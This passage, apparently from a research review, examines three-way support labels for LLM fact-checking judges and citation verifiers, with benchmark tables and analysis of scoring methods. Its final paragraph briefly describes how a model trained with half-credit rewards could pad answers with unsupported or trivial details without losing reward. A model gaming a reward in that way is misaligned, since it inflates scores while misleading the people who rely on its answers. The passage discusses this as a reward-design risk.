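| TruthfulQA, split reference | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| TruthfulQA, split both | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| ASQA, split answer | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| ASQA, holistic | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| ASQA, split reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
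| ASQA, split both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 |
| QAMPARI, split answer | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
| QAMPARI, holistic | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| QAMPARI, split reference | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| QAMPARI, split both | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

Half the answers in every dataset are copies of the reference, which the judges almost always accepted. A judge that answered "supported" every time would score 50%, so 56.5% on ASQA is a very poor result. The share of partially supported ASQA answers that each judge recognised shows the differences more clearly:

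| Method | Opus-4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split answer | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Holistic | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Split both | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Split reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

Opus-4.6 recognised 16% of the partial cases when it split the answer into claims and 87% when it split the reference, although it saw the same texts both times. One question was when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the answer gives only the first date. When the model split the answer, it found one claim, confirmed it and returned "supported". When it split the reference, it found that the answer lacked the date for the arch and returned "partially supported".

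Splitting an answer into claims can't reveal an omission, because whatever the answer leaves out isn't among its claims. If the reference supports everything in the answer, all *n* claims pass, however much of the reference the answer omits. The judge can still notice the gap because it has read the reference, but the procedure has no step that checks for omissions. On QAMPARI, where omissions are easy to see because an answer might list two products when the reference lists five, judges that split the answer still recognised 87% to 95% of the partial cases.

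When Zhang changed the answer-splitting prompt to mention completeness explicitly, Opus-4.6 stayed at 78% on a sample of 50 ASQA answers, while three holistic prompts reached between 88% and 94%. Allowing longer output made no difference either. On ASQA, splitting both the answer and the reference was less accurate than splitting the reference alone and used about a third more tokens.

On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, splitting the answer did slightly better than the holistic rubric. For example, when the answer was that you have to drive on the right side of the road and the reference was that it depends on the country, Opus-4.6 correctly labelled the answer unsupported after splitting it, but labelled it partially supported with the rubric. The gap was largest for Gemini Flash Lite, which recognised 93% of the wrong answers by splitting and 87% with the rubric.

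These results don't measure how well the judges recognise partial support as Kamoi and colleagues or Liu and colleagues define it. The partial answers are correct answers cut short, so no answer in the test combines a supported statement with an invented one. To catch the invented part, a judge would have to split the answer, or at least read it closely. Splitting the reference wouldn't help, because the invented detail doesn't appear there. The 95% for Opus-4.6 therefore measures how well it judges coverage, and a factuality checker with the same prompt could do far worse on a sentence like the one about Macquarie Island.

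### How looser labels reversed the ranking

Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand. These labels matched the mechanical ones for all 40 answers from TruthfulQA and QAMPARI but only 11 of the 20 from ASQA. In the other nine cases, the mechanical label was "partially supported" and the hand label was "supported". For instance, one question was when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The answer gave the correct date, 6 December 1865, but the reference also describes when Congress passed the amendment, which wasn't part of the question.

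The table shows how many of the 60 answers each judge labelled correctly, first by the mechanical labels and then by the hand labels.

| Judge | Split answer | Holistic | Split reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | 53, then 54 | 55, then 52 | 59, then 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49, then 54 | 50, then 53 | 56, then 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48, then 55 | 50, then 53 | 55, then 52 |

For every judge, splitting the reference fell from first to last, and splitting the answer rose from last to first. The nine disputed answers account for the whole change. Opus-4.6 lost nine points when it split the reference, so it must have labelled all nine partially supported. Gemini Flash Lite gained seven points when it split the answer, so it must have accepted eight of the nine, assuming it labelled none of them unsupported. These changes don't mean that either judge became better or worse at reading. Splitting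 the reference reports every omission, so it does worse whenever the person labelling doesn't mind omissions.

The hand labels came from one annotator, and some of the methods differed by only one or two answers, so the labels can't show which method people in general would prefer. But a test on answers that models had written freely gave a similar result. Zhang had Opus-4.6 and Sonnet-4.6 each answer 50 ASQA questions and treated the complete answers as supported. Judges that split the reference labelled only 19% to 36% of them as supported. Some of those answers were incomplete, so the "supported" labels are unreliable, but a checker that flags most complete-looking answers would be of little use for summaries.

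### Citation verifiers with a partial label

Several recent tools for checking academic citations have a label for partial support. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes one with four labels: supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. The tool removes phrases such as "Smith et al. found that" from the citing sentence, then searches the full text of the cited paper for relevant passages. It passes these to a language model, which returns a label, a confidence score and an explanation. Haan trained small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and found that they performed comparably to large commercial models.

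Haan's examples show how fine a judgement these labels require. Each of the three claims below exaggerates its source, yet each has a different label.

| Claim | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise guarantees a 50% lower risk of cardiovascular disease. | Exercise lowers the risk by up to 50% in some studies, and results vary. | partially supported |
| Drinking coffee cures cancer. | Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of certain cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive. | unsupported |
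| Vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis. | Effectiveness varies with age, dosage and existing deficiency. | uncertain |

The coffee claim goes further beyond its source than the exercise claim does, which may justify the stricter label. The label on the vitamin D claim is harder to explain, since a source that reports varying effectiveness plainly doesn't support "all cases". A model can't learn a clear boundary for how much exaggeration is too much if the labels it is trained on don't follow one.

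Other verifiers set the boundary differently. *RefVerifier* (2026) uses partial support for "minor overstatements, missing nuances, or scope shifts", and reserves "not supported" for claims that the evidence contradicts. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) grades citations as accurate, minor errors or major errors. A claim that goes beyond its source is a minor error if the source clearly supports at least one of the claim's statements and the claim has no major error. Annotators choose from six narrower categories, but the classifiers learn only the three grades.

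The most lenient scheme is in a prompt from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of mistakes by AI research agents. Here a statement is fully supported if the documents support "most information" in it, and partially supported if they support more than half. For a claim with four equally important parts, the difference from WiCE is considerable:

| Parts supported | WiCE | *Who is the Agent to Blame?* |
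|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | supported | fully supported |
| 3 of 4 | partially supported | fits both "fully supported" and "partially supported" |
| 2 of 4 | partially supported | partially supported |
| 1 of 4 | partially supported | no support |
| 0 of 4 | not supported | no support |

The third row follows the prompt's own example, which counts support for one of two key points as partial, even though one of two isn't more than half. A checker that perfectly followed either this prompt or WiCE's labelling would make many errors when scored against the other.

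Researchers also merge the labels in opposite ways when they report results. For LLM-AggreFact, *MiniCheck* counted partial support as unsupported. *InsightRAG* (2026), which presents a system for writing scientific surveys, has a judge assign one of three labels to each of 74 pairs of claims and cited papers, then counts partial support as supported. Confusing full with partial support changes only the strict rate, which counts partial support as unsupported, and confusing partial with no support changes only the lenient rate, which counts it as supported. If the judge resembles the NLI models of 2024, which were worse at telling partial support from none, the lenient rate will be less reliable.

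### What overall scores hide

Results for three-way checkers often combine all the labels. Zhang and colleagues ran a small three-way test of CoVer, their system for checking social media posts. CoVer had an accuracy of 80.6% and a macro-F1 of 68.0, compared with 66.5 for the best alternative. They give no separate score for partial support.

Macro-F1 gives each label equal weight, so it is harder to inflate than accuracy, but very different sets of per-label scores can produce the same average. If CoVer's F1 was 80 for both of the other labels, it would have been 44 for partial support. The weak label could instead have been "supported", as it was in the main two-way test, where refuted posts were far more common and CoVer's F1 was 92.0 for refuted posts but only 44.0 for supported ones.

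A checker can reach a macro-F1 in the sixties without recognising any partial support. On Liu and colleagues' data, for example, a checker could label every fully supported and unsupported citation correctly but call every partially supported one fully supported. Its F1 would be 90 for full support, 100 for no support and 0 for partial support, an average of 63. CoVer's 68.0 comes from different data with a different mix of labels, so the comparison shows only that the average is weak evidence of how well a checker recognises partial support.

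When a post mentioned a real event but added an unsupported cause, motive or generalisation, CoVer sometimes took evidence for the event as support for the whole post. Its designers suggest separating the facts of an event more carefully from claims about its causes, but they don't say how common this error was.

LLM judges can use the partial support label too rarely or too often. GPT-4.1 missed most of the partially supported ASQA answers when it split them, whereas GPT-4o chose partial support much more often than the human assessors at TREC. The tasks and definitions differed, so the contrast may have little to do with the models. Either way, no single correction, such as always lowering a judge's partial count, would suit every test.

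Checkers with only two labels disagree about the same borderline region, to judge by *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026). The researchers ran three verifiers on 300 cited sentences from AI systems that write scientific overviews. For two verifiers that both accept *a* citations, both reject *d* and disagree on *x*, they calculated agreement separately for each verdict:

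agreement on acceptance = 2*a* / (2*a* + *x*)

agreement on rejection = 2*d* / (2*d* + *x*)

Agreement between verifiers was 0.90 to 0.96 on acceptance but only 0.27 to 0.30 on rejection. In the middle of these ranges, two verifiers would both accept about 254 citations, both reject about 8 and disagree on about 38. Of the citations that one verifier rejected, another accepted 60% to 80%.

Some of the disputed citations may be partially supported, so the stricter verifier rejects them over a small gap while the other accepts them. This can't explain all the disagreement, because the strictest verifiers accepted only 25% of the citations that reliable human labels marked as supported. A third label would let verifiers flag a small gap without rejecting the citation, but it wouldn't correct a verifier that rejects most good citations. The researchers advise against comparing unsupported rates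 from different papers unless the papers used the same verifier and procedure.

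## Whether graded labels improve the measurement

Graded labels could improve a measurement of factual consistency by separating systems that yes/no labels score alike, bringing scores closer to a careful reader's judgement, making results more repeatable, or helping an editor see what to repair. Improving one of these can worsen another. For instance, adding a third label can give an editor more information, but it also gives annotators another boundary to disagree about.

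The cleanest test would have the same judges label the same claims twice, once with two labels and once with three, and check both sets of labels against an independent standard. No published experiment on support labels seems to have used this design. The studies below either changed something else along with the number of labels or graded something other than support.

### Clinical claims backed by quotes

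The most detailed three-way results come from *Verifiable by Construction*, the September 2026 study of clinical quotations. A language model wrote the study's 222 questions from four American guidelines on cardiovascular risk and diabetes. The questions ask for a fact, describe a patient, or ask how to discuss a treatment. For each question, fourteen models from six companies received the same guideline sections. They had to answer in two or three sentences and support every claim with a word-for-word quote.

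A program checked that each quote appeared in the guideline. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then read the question, the claim and its valid quotes, and labeled the claim fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. It labeled only 2 of 7,049 claims contradicted, so in practice it used three labels.

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The accompanying quote confirms the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so the claim is partially supported.

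The table covers claims with at least one valid quote. The half-credit scores follow from the published counts.

| Model | Claims | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Half-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 563 | 79.0% | 99.8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 527 | 76.9% | 100.0% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 522 | 73.8% | 99.8% | 0.87 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 612 | 73.5% | 99.8% | 0.87 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 580 | 66.9% | 99.3% | 0.83 |
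| GPT-5.4-mini | 418 | 62.4% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 511 | 60.5% | 100.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 195 | 44.1% | 83.1% | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.2 | 653 | 40.3% | 98.2% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 621 | 38.5% | 99.0% | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 348 | 38.2% | 92.0% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 645 | 37.8% | 99.7% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 207 | 36.2% | 87.4% | 0.62 |
| Kimi-K3 | 647 | 33.8% | 99.4% | 0.67 |

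The strict rate and the half-credit score rank the top seven models in the same order but differ on the models below them. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 has a higher strict rate than the company's larger Opus 5 (44.1% to 37.8%), but Opus has a higher lenient rate (99.7% to 83.1%) and a higher half-credit score (0.69 to 0.64). If partial support earns a credit of *w*, Opus scores 0.378 + 0.619*w* and Haiku scores 0.441 + 0.390*w*, so Opus leads when *w* is above about 0.27.

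The third label is most useful for comparing models with similar strict rates. Opus 5, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini all have strict rates between 36% and 39%, so they would score about the same on a yes/no benchmark. But only 0.3% of Opus 5's claims had no support at all, compared with 8% of GLM-4.7-Flash's and 13% of GPT-4.1-mini's.

For the eleven models with lenient rates above 98%, the third label adds very little to the strict rate, because about 99% of their claims that lack full support have partial support. The lenient rate alone would be a poor way to rank these models. Kimi-K3 and GPT-5-mini have lenient rates within half a point of each other, but their strict rates differ by 45 points.

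### How firm is the reversal?

Haiku's lead over Opus on the strict rate is fragile. Across three runs of the experiment, Haiku's strict rates were about 44%, 47% and 44%, and Opus's were about 38%, 44% and 44%, so the two tied in the third run. Opus led on the lenient rate by at least 16 points in every run. Haiku also led on the strict rate when two other LLM judges, GPT-5-mini and Grok-4.3, labelled the claims from the first run.

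The result also depends on the denominator. Haiku attached a valid quote to only 56.5% of its claims, while Opus did so for 98.0%. Of all claims, 24.9% of Haiku's and 37.1% of Opus's were fully supported, so Opus leads even by the strict standard.

In another test, the researchers changed one instruction in the prompt, asking for a quote that supports every point in the claim instead of a short quote. The strict rate rose for every model, by 11.3 points on average. It reached about 56% for Opus and 53% for Haiku, which put Opus ahead on both the strict and lenient rates. Opus's lenient rate stayed above 99%, so a benchmark that reported only that rate would not have shown the improvement.

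### Sentence length

Opus writes much longer sentences than Haiku, and this accounts for much of Haiku's lead on the strict rate.

| Model and claim length | Share of the model's claims | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Half-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, under 25 words | 17% | 59.3% | 98.1% | 0.79 |
| Opus 5, 25 to 34 words | 31% | 42.6% | 100.0% | 0.71 |
| Opus 5, 35 words or more | 52% | 28.1% | 100.0% | 0.64 |
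| Haiku 4.5, under 25 words | 62% | 47.1% | 80.2% | 0.64 |
| Haiku 4.5, 25 to 34 words | 23% | 44.4% | 84.4% | 0.64 |
| Haiku 4.5, 35 words or more | 15% | 31.0% | 93.1% | 0.62 |

If Opus had Haiku's mix of lengths but kept its own strict rate at each length, its overall strict rate would be about 51%, compared with Haiku's 44%. Length explains less of the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4's mix, Opus would reach about 45%, far below GPT-5.4's 77%.

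For Haiku, the strict rate falls with length and the lenient rate rises, because a longer claim has more parts that could fail and more that could succeed. If the evidence supports each of a claim's *n* parts independently with probability *p*, the expected half-credit score is

½ [*p*ⁿ + 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

When *p* is 0.9, this gives a half-credit score of 0.90 for a claim with one part, 0.86 for three, 0.80 for five and 0.67 for ten. The score approaches 0.5 as claims get longer, however accurate the writer is. For an accurate writer, half credit removes only about half of the penalty for long claims, because the lenient rate is already close to 100% and can't rise much. Opus shows the same pattern. Between its shortest and longest claims, its strict rate falls by 31 points and its half-credit score by 15. Averaging yes/no verdicts on the parts would avoid the problem, since the expected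 share of supported parts is *p* at any length.

### Agreement with human labels

In the clinical study, the third label barely reduced agreement between the judge and people. On the two annotators' 70 cases, merging partial support with no support would raise the judge's kappa only from 0.86 to 0.89 with one annotator and from 0.81 to 0.83 with the other. At TREC, where assessors worked from scratch, merging the same labels raised kappa from 0.33 to 0.47.

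The two annotators, both study authors, accepted all 30 of the judge's verdicts of full support, but one raised 4 of the 30 partial verdicts to full support and the other raised 5. If the judge was equally strict with every model, the annotators would have given Opus a strict rate of about 47% and Haiku about 50%. The judge's verdicts may therefore overstate both the amount of partial support and the gap between these two models.

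A checker for legal answers performed much worse with fine-grained labels. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent drafts an answer to a legal question and another audits each claim against the passage it cites. The audit labels each claim supported, partial, unsupported or miscited, meaning that the answer cites the wrong rule. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the audit's labels, and Qian and colleagues used the 131 claims on which the annotators agreed.

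When the three negative labels were merged, the audit detected claims that needed attention with an F1 of 0.837. With all four labels kept separate, it matched the annotators on only 45.8% of claims, with a kappa of 0.275.

F1 and kappa are different scales, so comparing those two figures exaggerates how much the extra labels lower performance. The published precision (0.802), recall (0.875) and sample size imply 77 correct flags, 19 false alarms, 11 misses and 24 claims correctly passed, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 for the yes/no verdict. The F1 is also less impressive than it looks. Because 88 of the 131 claims needed attention, a checker that flagged every claim would have an F1 of 0.80.

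The two annotators could apply the labels consistently, with a kappa of 0.846 on the original 148 claims. The audit was least reliable on the claims it labeled miscited, where the annotators confirmed only 15 of 35 verdicts. The miscited label concerns the choice of source as well as the degree of support, so GANDR doesn't show how well a checker would do with the usual three labels.

### A finer scale for relevance

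Relevance judging, a related task in which people or models decide whether a passage answers a search query, gives similar results. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models judge passages from two TREC competitions on two-point and four-point scales. The table gives each model's kappa with human labels.

| Model | 2019, two grades | 2019, four grades | 2020, two grades | 2020, four grades |
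|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.107 | 0.163 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.304 | 0.163 | 0.265 | 0.149 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.369 | 0.150 | 0.293 | 0.140 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.421 | 0.215 | 0.338 | 0.235 |

Agreement was lower with four grades in all eight comparisons. Yu and colleagues point out that this usually happens when there are more grades. Ordinary kappa also counts a miss by one grade as heavily as a miss by three. Most of the models' errors were mild. The models often gave an irrelevant passage a middle grade but rarely the top one.

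One finding by Yu and colleagues favours the longer scale. Models overrated fewer passages when they used four grades, which the researchers then merged into two, than when they chose between two grades directly. This is probably because the longer scale has a grade called "related" for passages that are on topic but don't answer the query. With only two grades, a model has to call such a passage relevant or irrelevant, and it often chooses relevant.

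A partial support label could help in the same way, even if a benchmark later merges it with "not supported". *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for this purpose when collecting extra correct answers to ambiguous questions. Four language models label each candidate answer supported, partially supported or not supported by the evidence found, and only "supported" counts as a vote for the answer. The researchers included the middle label to make borderline cases less likely to pass.

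Changing how a checker treats partial support can also make almost no difference to the result. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) checks whether some of an answer's sources support a claim while others contradict it. Its prompt normally counts partial support as support. On 100 examples, removing the references to partial support from the prompt raised F1 from 0.938 to 0.945 and accuracy from 92% to 93%, which is one more correct example.

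This difference is too small to favour either prompt, and neither had a separate label for partial support. The test was also insensitive to the change because a claim counts as conflicting if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. Relabelling a partly supportive source therefore matters only when no other source supports the claim.

### The same answers graded on three scales

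*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of scales, although it tested grading of whether answers were correct, not whether evidence supported them. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash compared 998 short answers with lists of accepted answers, using three prompts that asked for a score on a five-point scale, any score from 0 to 1, or a verdict of correct or incorrect. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers and judged 384 of them correct or incorrect.

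The third and fourth columns give the average score for wrong answers and the average shortfall from 1 for correct answers. Balanced error is the mean of the two. The last column gives the average difference between two runs on the same answer.

| Scale | AUROC | Score for wrong answers | Shortfall for correct answers | Balanced error | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.930 | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.0206 |
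| Any score from 0 to 1 | 0.921 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.0159 |
| Correct or incorrect | 0.894 | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.0183 |

The finer scales ranked answers better but didn't reduce the average error. A yes/no judge can't rank two answers it gives the same label. If such ties count as half right, the AUROC of a single yes/no run is exactly 1 minus its balanced error, or 0.888 here. Averaging two runs raised it slightly. The yes/no judge gave wrong answers less credit, which may matter more than ranking for filtering out errors. Repeatability didn't depend consistently on the number of grades.

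The five-point prompt covered completeness and precision as well as correctness, so some of the difference in AUROC may come from these added criteria rather than the scale.

Feng and colleagues also built a grader called FactForm, which offers a narrower comparison. A language model fills in a short form, and a program converts the entries into one of a few possible scores. The model also estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Giving that estimate a weight of 10% raised the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.985 and left the balanced error at 0.077. The average difference between runs grew slightly, from 0.0128 to 0.0136. Both versions use the same stored outputs, so differences in prompts or random variation can't explain the gain. However, the estimate adds the model's overall impression as well as finer steps, so the gain may not come from the finer steps alone.

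In earlier tests of four other graders, Feng and colleagues found that partial-credit verdicts were among the most likely to change when a model graded the same answer twice. They therefore gave similar scores to labels that are easily confused. Half credit likewise halves the change in score when a judge confuses full with partial support. But confusing partial with no support also changes the half-credit score, while it has no effect on the strict rate. Which score is more repeatable will depend on which of the two mistakes a judge makes more often.

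### Different judges, different amounts of support

The clinical study shows how much the labels can vary between judges, because three language models labelled the same 7,049 claims.

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 42.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.0% | 45.8% | 1.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 43.3% | 48.1% | 8.6% |

The kappa with DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.79 for GPT-5-mini and 0.65 for Grok-4.3. Grok found about seven times as many unsupported claims as GPT-5-mini did.

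The ranking of the fourteen models was more stable. Replacing DeepSeek with Grok as the judge reversed 5 of the 91 pairs of models on the strict rate and 4 on the half-credit score, including one pair that had been practically tied. Half credit therefore made the ranking barely more robust to the choice of judge. Half-credit scores vary less between runs, but they also differ less between models, so the lower variation doesn't by itself make the models easier to rank.

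### Smaller units or more labels?

Fine-grained annotation can mean smaller pieces of text or more labels for each piece. Most direct comparisons of fine and coarse annotation have tested smaller pieces. In *LongEval*, Krishna and colleagues compared ratings of whole summaries with yes/no judgements of each clause. The whole-summary ratings had more labels, with a scale of 1 to 100 for summaries of short stories and a five-point scale for summaries of biomedical papers.

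Clause labels improved consistency most for the stories, where the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100. It fell from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical papers, and only from 11.7 to 9.3 for biomedical summaries whose generators couldn't copy long phrases from the source.

Some of the improvement comes simply from averaging. If an annotator's mistakes on *K* clauses are independent, averaging over the clauses divides the random error by √*K*. The steadier scores were still useful. When Krishna and colleagues correlated automatic measures with the human scores for the biomedical summaries, the uncertainty in the correlations averaged 0.15 with clause labels and 0.35 with ratings of whole summaries. The comparison is less reliable for the stories, because different annotators gave the whole-summary ratings.

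Labelling clauses takes more work, but annotators may not need to label them all. Krishna and colleagues scored summaries using a random half of the clauses in each, and these scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with scores based on all the clauses. Using fewer clauses increased the differences between annotators.

Smaller units also help automatic checkers. *SummaC* (2021) raised one NLI model's performance from 56.4% to 73.5% by splitting the documents and summaries into smaller pieces.

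Both results support splitting a long text before judging it, but neither shows that a third label would help once the text is split. Testing this would require at least four conditions, with yes/no and three-way labels each applied to whole texts and to their parts.

### Finding what to repair

An editor who sees a label of partial support knows that something is missing, but not what. The clinical study therefore also classified, by type of error, the 3,145 claims that the judge had labelled partially supported or not supported. In 87% of them, the model had added a detail that the quotes didn't contain. In 9%, the quotes supported only a weaker recommendation, and in 4%, they supported the claim only for a narrower group of patients. In 12 claims, the model had presented an association as a cause.

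These categories are more useful to an editor than the support label. An added detail may need only another quote, while an exaggerated recommendation needs new wording. The categories also show that most partial support in this study fits the parts definition.

The researchers then had DeepSeek-V4-Flash look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that the original model had read. For each partially supported claim with added details, it had to copy out a passage that stated the missing part. It found an exact passage for 316 of Opus's 345 such claims. If those passages do supply the missing support, the share of all Opus's claims with full support rises from 37.1% to 85.1%. Haiku's share rises only from 24.9% to 38.6%, mainly because so many of its claims had no valid quote.

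The result suggests that Opus usually had evidence for what it wrote but quoted too little of it. The 85.1% figure may be too high, though. A program checked that the new passages matched the guideline word for word, but the researchers don't describe asking a judge whether each passage supplied the missing support for its claim.

The third label was also probably unnecessary for this repair. Of the 401 cited Opus claims without full support, 399 were partially supported, so a yes/no judge would have sent nearly the same claims to the search. The label could have made more difference for Haiku, where 33 of 109 such claims had no support. An editor might delete those 33 and search for evidence only for the rest. The study didn't compare repairs made with and without the label.

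Detailed feedback can make an answer worse if the verdicts are unreliable. In one version of GANDR, the system accepted an answer only if the audit verified at least 95% of its claims, and otherwise sent it back for rewriting, for up to three rounds. Of its final answers, 48.1% reached the right conclusion with citations that all led to retrieved passages, compared with 70.8% when a simple check of the answer's structure decided whether to accept it. Qian and colleagues found that the 95% rule triggered rewrites for almost every question and that quality fell with each round. They didn't test whether a yes/no audit would have given better instructions.

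Support labels also don't show how much the missing part matters. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. A quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and most of the others gave supplementary details. In each group, about 22% of the claims that the sources either supported or refuted were wrong. One question was whether ambulances in Japan are free. The answer wrongly said that calling one normally costs money, and also gave the number to call. The statement about the fee matters more because it answers the question.

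All six language models tested as checkers were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims. An average over all claims hides this weakness because the supplementary claims outnumber the direct answers. Half credit has a similar limitation, since a sentence scores 0.5 whether its unsupported part is the main point or a minor detail. An editor deciding what to repair first would need a separate label for importance.

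### Partial credit as a training reward

Graded scores can also serve as training rewards for language models. *A²Search* uses one to train a model to find all the valid answers to an ambiguous question. If the output has the right format and contains at least one accepted answer, the reward is

1 − α (1 − F1)

where F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of accepted answers that it found, and α determines how much an imperfect set of answers loses. An output in the right format with no correct answer earns 0.1. Suppose a question has three accepted answers and the model gives one of them and nothing else. Its F1 is 0.5, so it earns 1 − 0.5α. An all-or-nothing reward would treat this output like one with no correct answers.

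The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 46.2% for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the new model's training data also included extra accepted answers for 19.0% of the questions. It also measures how many correct answers a model finds, not how much of a claim its evidence supports.

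Half credit for partially supported sentences could be a riskier reward than F1. In the example above, adding a wrong answer lowers the F1 from 0.5 to 0.4. But a partially supported sentence gets 0.5 however many unsupported details it contains, so a model could add more without losing reward. A reward based on the share of supported parts would fall with each unsupported addition, although a model could still raise it by padding the answer with trivial facts.
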